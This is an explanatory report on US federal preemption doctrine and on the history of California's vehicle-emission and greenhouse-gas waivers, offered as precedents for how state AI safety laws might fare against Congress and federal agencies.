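# When States Regulate First: Precedents from Car Emissions, Tobacco, Climate and Privacy, and What They Suggest for State AI Safety Laws

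## How a state rule can become national, and how Congress can override it

In the United States, Congress and the states can both regulate products and the companies that sell them, and for many technologies a state acted first. California limited exhaust from new cars in the early 1960s, when no federal limit existed. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in 2014. Since 2025, a few states have passed safety laws for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which these laws define by the computing power used to train them. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

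State laws of this kind often start when a group that cannot get a bill through Congress gets it passed in a large state instead. The industry then faces a rule in one state while it sells the same product in all the others. Some of these state rules became national standards, and Congress replaced others with weaker federal law. In some fields, decades have passed without any federal statute. The same few legal rules govern all of these outcomes.

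### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes "the Laws of the United States" the supreme law of the land and binds the judges of every state to follow them. It is the basis for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The clause determines which law a judge must apply when a valid federal law and a state law conflict, but it does not give Congress any power to legislate.

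*Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), sorts Supreme Court cases by how Congress shows its intent to override state law. In express preemption, Congress states that intent in the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enforce laws relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. In field preemption, federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. States may not run their own registration of foreign nationals, even on terms identical to the federal ones, because Congress has already provided a full set of rules. In conflict preemption, a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law obstructs Congress's goals. For example, when federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change an approved label, state injury law could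 not in effect require them to add a warning.

Conflict preemption is broader than its name suggests. Adkins and colleagues explain that the Court has treated complying with both laws as "impossible" even when the company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market. The Court has also found that Congress meant certain federal rules to be the maximum that can be required of a company, so that a stricter state rule obstructs the federal purpose. Even when a federal statute has a clause specifying what it preempts, courts can find that it preempts more. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety regulation preempted injury claims under state law, although the statute's preemption clause did not cover them. A state legislature therefore cannot tell from the wording of a federal statute alone whether its own law will be preempted.

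States can still argue that the Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not displace state laws on health, safety and welfare unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". But the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it applies when a statute contains an express preemption clause.

### Five things Congress can do to one product rule

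Suppose a state requires every portable electric heater sold there to switch off within ten seconds of tipping over, and no federal rule covers this. Congress can respond in several ways.

Congress could set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed. If it required every heater in the country to switch off within thirty seconds, buyers in states with no rule of their own would gain some protection, and a state with a ten-second rule could keep it. Duke University (2022) describes this arrangement as express preemption combined with a clause that exempts stricter state requirements.

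Congress could instead make thirty seconds a ceiling, meaning that states may not set a stricter limit. The state would then lose its ten-second rule, though manufacturers could still fit a faster switch. Congress can decide how strict the federal rule is separately from whether states may go further. A ten-second ceiling would apply the state's standard nationwide, while a sixty-second ceiling would give the state's residents less protection than their own law did.

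With a waiver, Congress could keep thirty seconds as the national ceiling but let the state apply to a federal agency for permission to enforce its own rule. The most important waiver in the history of state regulation is the one under section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which lets California enforce its own standards for new vehicles. Officials decide on each waiver, so its value to the state depends partly on who runs the agency.

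Congress could also add a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal act leaves in force. A heater statute might displace state rules on switches but keep state fire codes for rented housing and injured customers' right to sue the manufacturer under state law. Much of the bargaining over a preemption bill concerns this list, because a ceiling with many exceptions may displace few state laws.

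Finally, a moratorium bans state regulation for a set time, with or without a federal rule in its place. Congress could forbid states from enforcing any law on heater switches for ten years and require nothing of manufacturers in the meantime. It came close to doing this for AI in 2025. A provision in that year's budget bill, quoted in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years, without any federal substitute. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

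### Limits on Congress

Congress may not simply order the states to stop legislating. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred most states from authorizing sports betting, but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its own prohibitions on sports betting at Atlantic City's casinos and at the state's racetracks. The National Collegiate Athletic Association and the professional leagues sued and won in the lower courts, but seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018).

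Justice Alito's opinion is based on the principle that the Constitution gives Congress power to regulate individuals, not states. A statute that preempts state law must therefore rest on a power that the Constitution grants to Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, and must be best read as regulating private actors. The ban on authorizing sports betting failed the second requirement. It did not prohibit anyone from opening a betting business, with or without a state's permission, and it gave nobody a federal right to take bets, so it was only a command to state legislatures. Alito forbids such commands partly to protect political accountability, because voters cannot tell whom to blame when a state regulates only because Congress has ordered it to.

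The Court looks at a statute's effect rather than its wording. The airline clause also reads like an order to the states, but the Court accepted it because its effect is to give airlines a federal right to set their fares and routes, subject only to federal constraints. Congress can still offer states a role under *Murphy*. The federal law on surface coal mining lets a state run the program itself or leave it to a federal agency, and the Court has upheld that arrangement because the state can decline.

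A moratorium without a federal replacement is harder to classify. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study of earlier technologies for the Carnegie Endowment, read *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme for the private actors in it. A defender of the heater moratorium could cite the airline case and answer that the moratorium gives manufacturers a federal right to sell heaters free of state switch rules, and that conferring a right on private actors is enough. An opponent could reply that airlines remained under some federal constraints, whereas heater makers would be under none. The opinion in *Murphy* supports parts of both arguments. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by attaching even a mild federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that it does not typically preempt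 state law without a federal replacement.

### Limits on the states

The states face a looser limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have long read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce as an unwritten restriction on the states, even where Congress has passed no law. It mainly bans protectionism. New York could not bar out-of-state farmers from selling milk below the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers, and Arizona could not require growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona.

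A law that treats everyone alike but mostly burdens people in other states is a harder problem. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale in the state of whole pork from pigs confined so that they couldn't lie down, stand up or turn around freely. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost. Two farm organizations sued. They conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued for an "almost per se" rule against any state law that has the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state.

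All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), according to Texas A&M AgriLife's *United States Supreme Court Allows Proposition 12 to Stand* (2023). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that virtually all state laws have ripple effects beyond the state's borders. A rule against such effects would endanger laws that everyone had assumed were valid.

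The justices divided on the farmers' other argument, based on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows courts to strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. Four justices concluded that the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden. Justice Barrett thought they had, but that judges could not weigh higher production costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Chief Justice Roberts and three others dissented in part and would have let the suit continue. *Pike* therefore remains good law, and courts could still strike down a state rule that imposes heavy costs elsewhere for little local benefit. The ten-second heater rule would probably stand, since it binds local and distant manufacturers equally and addresses fires in the state's own homes. Exempting heaters assembled in the state would put the rule at serious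 risk.

*Pork Producers* protects state laws against challenges in court, but Congress can still override them. The Court noted that Congress had the power to regulate the pork trade and that many producers had urged it to act, but that it had not yet passed any law that might displace Proposition 12.

### Why an executive order is not enough

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself displace any state law. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an executive order is not a statute, that a president generally cannot preempt state law without Congress, and that this order does not purport to do so.

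A federal regulation can preempt state law only if Congress has given the agency the authority to do so. An executive order can direct officials to pursue lawsuits, regulations or a draft bill, but only the results of that work can displace state law. In Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025), legal experts objected that Congress had never authorized the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, to preempt state AI laws through its power over deceptive practices. The Brennan Center points out that the Supreme Court has ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to agencies' interpretations of statutes. An agency's own reading of a statute is therefore little help in persuading a court that it has such authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026), the main federal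 attempts to override state AI laws, from Trump's order through the following year, were the order itself, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

### Four routes from one state to the country

A state rule can spread without any other government acting, if companies decide to make one product for all states. The decision is largely one of cost. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million heaters a year, 120,000 of them in the state with the ten-second rule, and the faster switch adds $2 to each. Fitting it to every heater costs $2 million. Fitting it only to heaters bound for that state costs $240,000, plus whatever the company spends on keeping two designs, two stocks and two sets of paperwork. Once that extra spending passes $1.76 million, the single national design is cheaper. In general, a company goes national when

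F > c × (N − n)

where F is the yearly cost of keeping two versions, c the added cost per unit, N national sales and n sales in the strict state. The company can also leave the state, and will if its profits there are smaller than the cheapest way of complying. A large market thus helps the state twice, because it narrows the gap between N and n and makes leaving expensive.

The result is a de facto national standard, a state rule that companies follow nationwide although only one state requires it. In his book *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" for the wider tendency of strict standards in a large, rich market to raise standards elsewhere. He contrasted it with the "Delaware effect", in which governments compete for business by loosening their rules. Vogel's term covers changes in law as well as in company practice, since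 producers who have already paid to meet a strict standard have a reason to want other governments to impose it on their rivals. A standard that depends on company practice alone is fragile, because officials in other states cannot enforce it and companies may drop it as soon as the original state repeals the rule or the costs change.

Other states can also copy the law, and each one that does adds buyers under the rule and officials to enforce it. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Connecticut and Maine wrote their laws on labels for genetically modified food to take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. But legislatures rarely copy a law word for word, and differences in definitions and deadlines soon produce a patchwork of differing state rules for one national market. The industry often responds by asking Congress for a single federal rule, a move known as defensive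 preemption.

Congress may copy a state's rule into federal law. By then the state has shown what the rule costs and whether companies can meet it, and state officials have a working program to defend when negotiations over the federal law begin. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that a state may legislate in order to win changes to a coming federal law or an exemption from it.

The remaining route is through the courts. State attorneys general can sue an industry together and settle on terms that govern how its companies do business in all the participating states, as they did with the largest cigarette makers in 1998. These terms don't need a vote in Congress and can go beyond what most legislatures would have passed. But they bind only the companies that sign, so a settlement needs some way to deal with competitors that don't.

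### Five endings, and what makes a rule durable

Each historical case can end in one of five ways. The table again starts with one state that has a ten-second rule.

| Ending | What becomes of the heater rule |
|---|---|
| Federal floor | Congress requires thirty seconds everywhere. The state keeps its ten, and any other state may go further. |
| Federal ceiling of similar strength | Congress requires about ten seconds everywhere, and states may not add to it. |
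| Weaker federal ceiling | Congress requires sixty seconds everywhere, and the state loses its stricter rule. |
| Uniformity without Congress | No federal statute passes, but companies fit the ten-second switch nationwide or nearly every state adopts much the same rule. |
| Stalemate | No federal statute passes. Some states have rules, which differ, others have none, and the federal bills fail. |

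Here, a "weaker" federal ceiling is one that is weaker than the strictest state rule Congress displaced, and the comparison has to include enforcement. If the state gave customers a private right of action, meaning they could sue over a breach of the statute, and Congress kept the same requirement but left enforcement to one federal agency, the law would be weaker in practice. Waivers also complicate the classification, because the same federal rule is a ceiling for most states and close to a floor for the state that holds the waiver.

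An ending may also be temporary. A stalemate can last thirty years and then give way to a statute, and a new administration can withdraw a waiver that its predecessor granted. In all the cases here, a rule counts as durable if it is still in force, with its main duties intact, after control of the White House or Congress has changed. A heater rule would fail this test if it stayed on the books but a new administration stretched its ten-second limit to sixty. A rule that has not yet been through a change of control is untested. A durable rule can still be weak. A weak federal ceiling can outlast several presidents, partly because the industry that asked for it has every reason to defend it.

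## California's car emission rules, 1959 to 1990: a federal standard with an exception for one state

California's limits on car exhaust are the best-known American case of a state regulating first. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits for new cars but let California continue under a waiver. Both the ban and the exception are still in the Clean Air Act.

### From Los Angeles smog to the first exhaust limits

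Los Angeles had suffered from eye-stinging smog since the 1940s. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight produces this smog from hydrocarbons, which are largely unburned fuel, and nitrogen oxides, which form in hot engines. The city had many cars, and the mountains around it trapped the polluted air.

A 1959 California statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), gave the state's director of public health until February 1, 1960, to determine the highest exhaust emissions compatible with public health, including "prevention of irritation to the senses". A 1960 statute created a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board to test devices that might meet those limits. New cars would need exhaust controls only after the board had approved at least two devices, so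 the requirement depended on proof that the technology existed.

The first controls targeted emissions from the crankcase, the housing around the engine's main shaft. Gases leaked past the pistons into the crankcase, and engines of the time vented them straight into the air. Positive crankcase ventilation sends these gases back into the engine, which burns them. Carmakers fitted it to new cars in California first and nationwide within about two years, well before any federal rule.

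Exhaust was harder to control. California limited hydrocarbons to 275 parts per million and carbon monoxide to 1.5 percent, and the carmakers said they could not meet these limits until the 1967 models. But in 1964 the board approved four devices from other companies, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found that they could meet the deadline by modifying their own engines.

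### Why carmakers asked for a federal rule

According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the car industry opposed California's rules before they passed, then argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor other states needed to follow. It called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian later used this reversal as evidence for a general theory of why industries seek federal regulation.

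The change made commercial sense. A carmaker could cope with one strict state, but several states with different limits and test methods could require several versions of each model. Different states might also set the strictest limits for different pollutants. Engineers had to settle a design years before the car went on sale, when some states might not have finished their rules.

Federal officials made much the same argument. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), who asked a Senate subcommittee in 1965 to imagine Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each passing a different law. He said that if you were a carmaker trying to design for all of them, you "would go out of your mind".

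Congress responded with the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965, which authorized HEW to set emission standards for new vehicles but did not preempt state standards. HEW's first limits, for 1968 models, largely copied California's limits for 1966 models. Carmakers still had no protection from state rules, and states continued to prepare them.

### The 1967 fight

In 1967 the carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard, and HEW supported them. Both chambers accepted the argument. The Senate committee found that different state standards would disrupt the industry and raise prices for consumers. The House committee emphasized that carmakers had to make decisions far ahead of production and needed clear, consistent answers about what the law would require.

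At first Congress leaned toward preempting all fifty states, but California's delegation objected. Senator George Murphy, a Republican, led the effort to exempt the state, arguing that California would act as a "testing agent" for pollution controls and that the whole country would benefit from its research. The Senate bill directed HEW to waive preemption for California unless the department made specific findings against the state.

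The House committee preferred a weaker exception promoted by John Dingell of Michigan, the center of the car industry. Under it, California would have lost the power to write its own limits and would have had to ask HEW to set stricter federal ones for cars sold in the state. Representative John Moss, a California Democrat, and the rest of the state's delegation fought the change on the House floor, and the House restored the Senate's approach.

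Congress had reason to agree, because Los Angeles had unusually bad smog and California had a working program when the federal one had barely begun. The exception was also cheap for carmakers, who would face "only one potential variation" from the national standard, as the Senate committee noted. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1996), the D.C. Circuit described the bargain as leaving carmakers with two standards, when they had wanted one and feared 51.

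The law offers a waiver to any state that had adopted emission standards for new vehicles, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. It does not name California, but only California met that condition. New York and Pennsylvania had helped create the threat that led Congress to act, but they had no finished standards and lost the power to write their own.

The ban, now section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, prohibits states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles. Courts have read this phrase broadly, according to the National Research Council. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court applied it against a Los Angeles air-quality agency that had required operators of vehicle fleets to buy cleaner models. The Court treated the purchase rules as emission standards even though they regulated buyers rather than manufacturers. States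 kept more power over cars already on the road, including the power to restrict how people use them.

### How the waiver works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), created in 1970, took over HEW's role. The procedure begins when the California Air Resources Board, the successor to the 1960 board, adopts a standard. California must determine that its standards will be at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones. EPA then invites public comment and offers a hearing.

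EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of three things:

- California's determination that its standards are protective enough was arbitrary and capricious, the usual legal term for a decision without a reasonable basis.
- California does not need its own standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards or their enforcement procedures are not consistent with section 202(a), the part of the act that governs federal vehicle standards. In practice EPA asks whether the necessary technology exists, or whether carmakers have enough time to develop it at a reasonable cost.

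EPA therefore does not decide whether California's policy is wise. But the original version of the waiver required every California limit to be at least as strict as the corresponding federal one. This constrained the state because it wanted very low nitrogen oxide emissions, and the engineering needed to achieve them could make it harder to meet the federal limit on carbon monoxide.

In 1977 Congress changed the test so that California's standards need only be as protective as federal ones "in the aggregate". For 1980 models, California's nitrogen oxides limit was stricter than the federal one (1.0 gram per mile against 2.0), but its carbon monoxide limit was looser (9 grams against 7). Under the old test, the carbon monoxide limit would have disqualified the state's standards.

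The courts soon had to determine how much deference Congress had intended. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Motor and Equipment Mfrs. Ass'n, Inc. v. E.P.A.* (1979), usually known as *MEMA*. California's staff had found that cars on the road controlled pollution less well than the prototypes carmakers submitted for approval, and they blamed poor maintenance for part of the difference. The state therefore limited the maintenance that carmakers could require of owners. Owners who neglected required maintenance lost warranty protection, so a shorter list of required work gave carmakers more reason to build durable parts.

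EPA granted a waiver for these limits in 1978. General Motors, Chrysler, parts makers and others sued, and the court rejected their challenge. According to the National Research Council, the decision established that California's rules are presumed to qualify for a waiver and that opponents have to prove otherwise.

The presumption has limits. In another case that year, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Motors Corporation v. Blum* (1979), the court partly reversed a waiver for California's nitrogen oxide limit of 1.0 gram per mile. Congress had given small carmakers two extra years to meet the stricter federal limit and allowed them 2.0 grams per mile until then. The court held that California had to honor that extra time, so it could not enforce its limit against American Motors on the original schedule.

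Delay can also weaken a waiver, even if EPA never refuses it. In August 1990, California asked EPA to approve rules for onboard diagnostics, the computers that detect faulty emission controls, on 1994 and later models. EPA approved the rules in October 1996. In August 1999, it ruled on California's limits on fuel vapors from 1996 to 1998 models, after all three model years had ended. The National Research Council attributes such delays to the technical analysis, the required public comment, California's own late filings and revisions, and possibly a lack of EPA staff and money.

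### Section 177 and the right to copy

The 1977 amendments also let other states adopt California's limits on car emissions. Many were failing to meet federal air-quality standards and could not set their own limits on car emissions. Under section 177, a state qualifies if it has a federally approved plan for meeting those standards. Its limits must be identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and both California and the adopting state must adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. The adopting state does not need its own waiver from EPA.

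The requirement that other states copy California's text exactly protected carmakers. They already had to build cars to California's standards, so if another state adopted the same standards, they would have to build more of those cars but not design a new one. In 1990 Congress reinforced this protection by forbidding states to take any action that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal car.

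An unintended effect of the "aggregate" test made Section 177 more important. Before 1977, any car that met California's limits also met the federal ones. Some carmakers sold their California models throughout the western states, and others sold them nationwide. The carmakers' choices alone had made California's rule a de facto national standard for those models.

Once California could set a looser limit on one pollutant, cars built to its standards no longer necessarily complied with federal law. Ford wanted to keep selling these cars nationwide and told EPA that they would cost less and use less gasoline than cars built to the federal standard. EPA refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). A car that met only California's standards could not be sold in a state that applied the federal ones. By giving California more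 freedom to design its own rules, Congress had made it harder for companies to spread those rules voluntarily, and their spread now depended on other legislatures adopting them.

Few states adopted California's vehicle standards quickly, but by 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. California and these states accounted for about 40 percent of new light vehicles registered in the country in 2023.

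### One rule from Sacramento to New York

In 1988 California's legislature ordered the Air Resources Board to cut vehicle emissions as much as possible. The board responded in 1990 with the low-emission vehicle program, which covered model years 1994 to 2003.

The program set different limits for several categories of car, from "transitional" low-emission cars to cars with no exhaust. Each carmaker's sales in the state also had to meet an average limit for organic gases, which contribute to smog. This limit fell from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. If half of a company's cars emitted 0.125 grams per mile and the other half 0.040, the company would have averaged 0.0825. That met the 1999 limit of 0.113 but not the 2000 limit of 0.073, so the company would have had to sell a larger share of the cleaner cars or reduce emissions from the others. Large carmakers also had to make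 zero-emission vehicles a certain share of their sales.

EPA granted the waiver in January 1993. During its review, it concluded that the act gave it no authority to consider the consequences of other states copying the program. It could examine only California's case for the standards, even though its decision would make them available to much of the country.

New York, which estimated that ten million of its residents lived in areas that failed the federal ozone standard, adopted the program under section 177. The carmakers sued in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. New York State Dept. of Environmental Conservation*. One of their main complaints was that New York had copied California's vehicle standards but not its requirements for cleaner gasoline. They argued that the same car would perform differently on New York fuel, and that this would in effect force them to build a third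 vehicle. A federal appeals court ruled in 1994 that New York did not have to copy the fuel rules.

New York was less successful in a later case. In 1996 California dropped the early years of its zero-emission sales requirement, but New York kept them. The carmakers sued again, and in 1998 the same appeals court held that the sales requirement was an emission standard, so New York could have it only if California did. A state that copies California under section 177 gets stricter limits than the federal ones, but it can't set those limits itself and must relax them when California does.

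### Which California limits became federal

The California Air Resources Board's *Pollution standards authorized by the California waiver* credits the state's rules with many technologies, including evaporative controls, the catalytic converter and the "check engine" light. It also claims that an average new car now emits over 99 percent less smog-forming pollution than a car of the 1970s. The board has an interest in presenting its rules favorably, and Congress deserves part of the credit for the catalytic converter.

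In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of 90 percent in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975. Carmakers said they could not meet the deadline, and in 1973 EPA postponed it and set interim limits for 1975 models. These were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in most of the country, but 0.9 and 9 grams in California. The stricter limits pushed carmakers to fit their California cars with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. They also fitted converters to most 1975 models sold elsewhere. California served as the place to introduce the technology, but a federal statute had created the demand for it.

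Later limits usually applied in California first. The table gives them in grams per mile, by model year.

| Limit | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1977 | 1980 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1.0 | 1980 | 1981 |
| Hydrocarbons other than methane, 0.25 | Phased in from 1993 | Phased in from 1994 |
| Average for organic gases, about 0.075 | 2000 | 2001, by agreement with carmakers |

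In the first two rows, California reached national targets early. Congress had already written those limits, or the cuts they were based on, into federal law. The third row is stronger evidence of California's influence. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress adopted California's existing limits of 0.25 grams for hydrocarbons other than methane and 0.4 grams for nitrogen oxides. By then California had moved on to the low-emission program.

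That program spread through a deal made outside Congress. The 1990 amendments barred EPA from tightening the new federal limits before the 2004 model year. Northeastern states with bad ozone could still adopt California's program, and several were doing so or considering it. Carmakers offered instead to sell cleaner cars nationwide if those states would accept them in place of California's rules. EPA completed the resulting National Low Emission Vehicle program in 1998. Carmakers joined voluntarily, but the program's limits, which were modeled on California's, became enforceable once they had joined. The cleaner cars reached participating northeastern states with the 1999 models and the rest of the country outside California with the 2001 models. A few states, including New York and Massachusetts, kept California's program instead.

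As in the 1960s, the carmakers accepted a stricter national standard to avoid a growing number of state programs. This time, section 177 already required those programs to copy California's rules exactly, but even identical programs were enough to make the industry negotiate. One reason is that the low-emission program averaged each company's sales state by state, so a carmaker had to manage its mix of cars separately in every state that adopted it.

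### How many waivers California has received

Published counts of California's waivers range from about 50 to more than 100. The Congressional Research Service gives the higher figure, but its total includes three kinds of decision. Some are full waivers for new road vehicles. Others are authorizations for engines in lawnmowers, boats and other off-road equipment, under a parallel procedure Congress added in 1990. The rest are rulings that an amended rule falls "within the scope" of an earlier waiver and needs no full review. Counts near 50 probably include only full waivers, or group the decisions on one program together.

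Sources also differ on how many requests EPA has refused. The Congressional Research Service lists only one refusal, the 2008 denial of a request to regulate greenhouse gases. The National Research Council cites decisions in 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1975 that denied requests in whole or in part, and others that granted a waiver only on conditions. The two accounts are compatible if the Congressional Research Service counts partial denials as grants. By either count, EPA has approved most of California's requests. The total is a weak measure of the waiver's importance, however, because a ruling on a revised test procedure counts as much as the approval of the low-emission program.

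### What depended on California's early start

The history of car emissions shows that a state can keep writing stricter rules after Congress has taken over a field, and that federal law can later match them. Congress kept California's exception in major revisions of the Clean Air Act in 1970, 1977 and 1990, under presidents of both parties, and strengthened it in 1977. Environmental Protection's *Government Study Finds California's Emissions Standards Scientifically Sound* (2006) reports that a National Research Council committee still found California's approach justified almost four decades after the 1967 act.

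It is harder to show that California caused the federal standards. Congress had its own reasons to act on air pollution by 1970, and the 90 percent cuts it ordered that year went well beyond copying California's rules. California most clearly influenced the timing and design of federal rules. It gave the industry a reason to want them, and the state's engineers could show what new cars could achieve.

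California's exception depended on conditions few other states could have met. California had adopted standards before the cutoff date, and it had technical staff able to enforce them and smog bad enough to support a claim of special need. It also had a large delegation in Congress, with members of both parties willing to defend the program. Most importantly, it was the only exception, which carmakers could accept because it gave them only two standards to meet. The same argument would have failed for a second state with different limits.

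The exception also does not cover everything California might want to regulate. When Congress brought off-road engines into the act in 1990, it barred every state, including California, from setting standards for new locomotives and for smaller engines in new farm and construction equipment. In 2003 Congress took away other states' right to copy California's standards for small gasoline engines, such as those in lawnmowers, but let California keep setting them.

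## California's greenhouse-gas rules for cars since 2002: adopted nationally, then revoked and contested

When Congress let California keep its own car standards in 1967, the state was fighting smog over Los Angeles. In 2002 California began using the same power against carbon dioxide, which mixes through the atmosphere and does no more harm near the car that emits it than elsewhere. EPA has since refused California permission to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, granted it, withdrawn it and restored it. Each of the last three decisions followed a change of party in the White House. In 2025 Congress also intervened, through a procedure that makes its decisions harder to reverse.

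### The Pavley law and the 2008 refusal

In July 2002, Governor Gray Davis signed a bill by Fran Pavley, a Democrat in the state assembly. The Pavley law required the Air Resources Board to achieve the "maximum feasible and cost-effective" reduction in greenhouse gases from passenger vehicles, starting with 2009 models. The board could not do this by taxing fuel, lowering speed limits or banning sport utility vehicles, so it had to rely on vehicle technology.

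In 2004 the board limited the average emissions of each company's new vehicles. The limit for passenger cars and small trucks was 323 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in 2009, falling to 205 grams in 2016. Larger vehicles had looser limits.

Carmakers sued, arguing that the state had written a fuel-economy rule under another name. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 makes the federal Department of Transportation responsible for fuel-economy standards and preempts state laws "related to" them. The two kinds of rule are closely connected, because burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide:

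miles per gallon ≈ 8,887 ÷ grams of carbon dioxide per mile

A limit of 205 grams therefore equals about 43 miles per gallon, although a company could meet part of it without improving fuel economy, for example by reducing leaks from air conditioners. Federal judges in Vermont and California rejected the carmakers' argument in 2007, but California still needed a waiver to enforce its limits.

California had applied for a waiver in December 2005. The Bush administration's EPA first argued that the Clean Air Act did not cover greenhouse gases, but the Supreme Court rejected that position in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In December 2007, EPA administrator Stephen Johnson announced that he would refuse the waiver, and published the formal decision in March 2008.

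Johnson relied on the "compelling and extraordinary conditions" test. He concluded that Congress had local problems in mind, such as Los Angeles smog, whereas greenhouse gases from anywhere in the world affect California and other states too. California answered that the test concerned its need for a separate vehicle program as a whole, which its smog plainly justified. EPA had usually read the test that way. A House committee later found that the agency's career staff had unanimously supported granting the waiver.

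### The 2009 bargain

By early 2009, 13 other states had adopted California's limits under section 177. Six days after taking office, President Obama told EPA to reconsider its refusal. The carmakers were in a weak position because sales had collapsed and General Motors and Chrysler depended on federal loans. They also faced three sets of rules: federal fuel-economy standards, the greenhouse-gas limits that EPA was likely to write after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and California's limits, which each company would have to meet separately for its sales in each state that had adopted them.

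In May 2009, the White House announced a deal with California and the carmakers. EPA and the Department of Transportation would write matching national standards for 2012 to 2016 models, EPA under the Clean Air Act and the department under the 1975 act. California would treat any company that met the national standards as having met its own. The carmakers would drop their lawsuits and not challenge the waiver. EPA granted the waiver on June 30, 2009.

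The national standards required an average of 250 grams per mile in 2016, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon. They tightened more slowly than California's but reached roughly the same level by that year. California thus gave up some early reductions in its own market to get similar reductions in every state. It kept its legal authority, which would matter again if the federal government later weakened the national standards.

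Car dealers and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the waiver anyway. The D.C. Circuit dismissed their case in 2011. They could not show that the waiver harmed them, partly because the carmakers were by then following the national standards.

In 2011 the administration reached a second agreement, with 13 carmakers and California, on standards for 2017 to 2025 models. The standards aimed for 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, or 54.5 miles per gallon, by 2025. California included its own version in its Advanced Clean Cars program, which also tightened smog limits and required companies to sell more zero-emission vehicles. EPA granted a waiver for the program in January 2013. The carmakers secured a formal review of the federal standards for 2022 to 2025 models before those standards took effect, in case the technology proved too expensive or buyers did not want it. The review also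 gave the next administration a convenient opportunity to reopen the agreement.

### The 2019 withdrawal and a divided industry

Carmakers asked the new Trump administration to reconsider the later standards. Most wanted a slower schedule that California would also accept. In 2018 the administration proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and cancel California's authority. California then amended its rules to accept compliance with the original federal standards but not with weaker ones. If both governments had carried out their plans, carmakers would have faced a market divided between two sets of standards. In June 2019, 17 companies asked the two sides to resume negotiations.

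Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen instead made a deal with California that July, and Volvo joined later. They promised to cut the average emissions of the cars they sold nationwide by 3.7 percent a year from 2022 to 2026, a somewhat slower pace than the Obama-era schedule. In return they got a predictable standard for one national fleet. The five companies pledged to follow California's rules whatever happened in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to further dissolve California's clean car rules* (2026).

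In September 2019 the Department of Transportation issued a regulation declaring that the 1975 act preempted state limits on carbon dioxide from cars and state requirements to sell zero-emission vehicles. At the same time, EPA withdrew the corresponding parts of California's 2013 waiver for 2021 and later models. It cited the department's regulation and returned to Johnson's reading of "compelling and extraordinary conditions". California and its allies objected that the Clean Air Act gives EPA no power to withdraw a waiver it has already granted. EPA replied that the power to grant a waiver includes the power to reconsider it.

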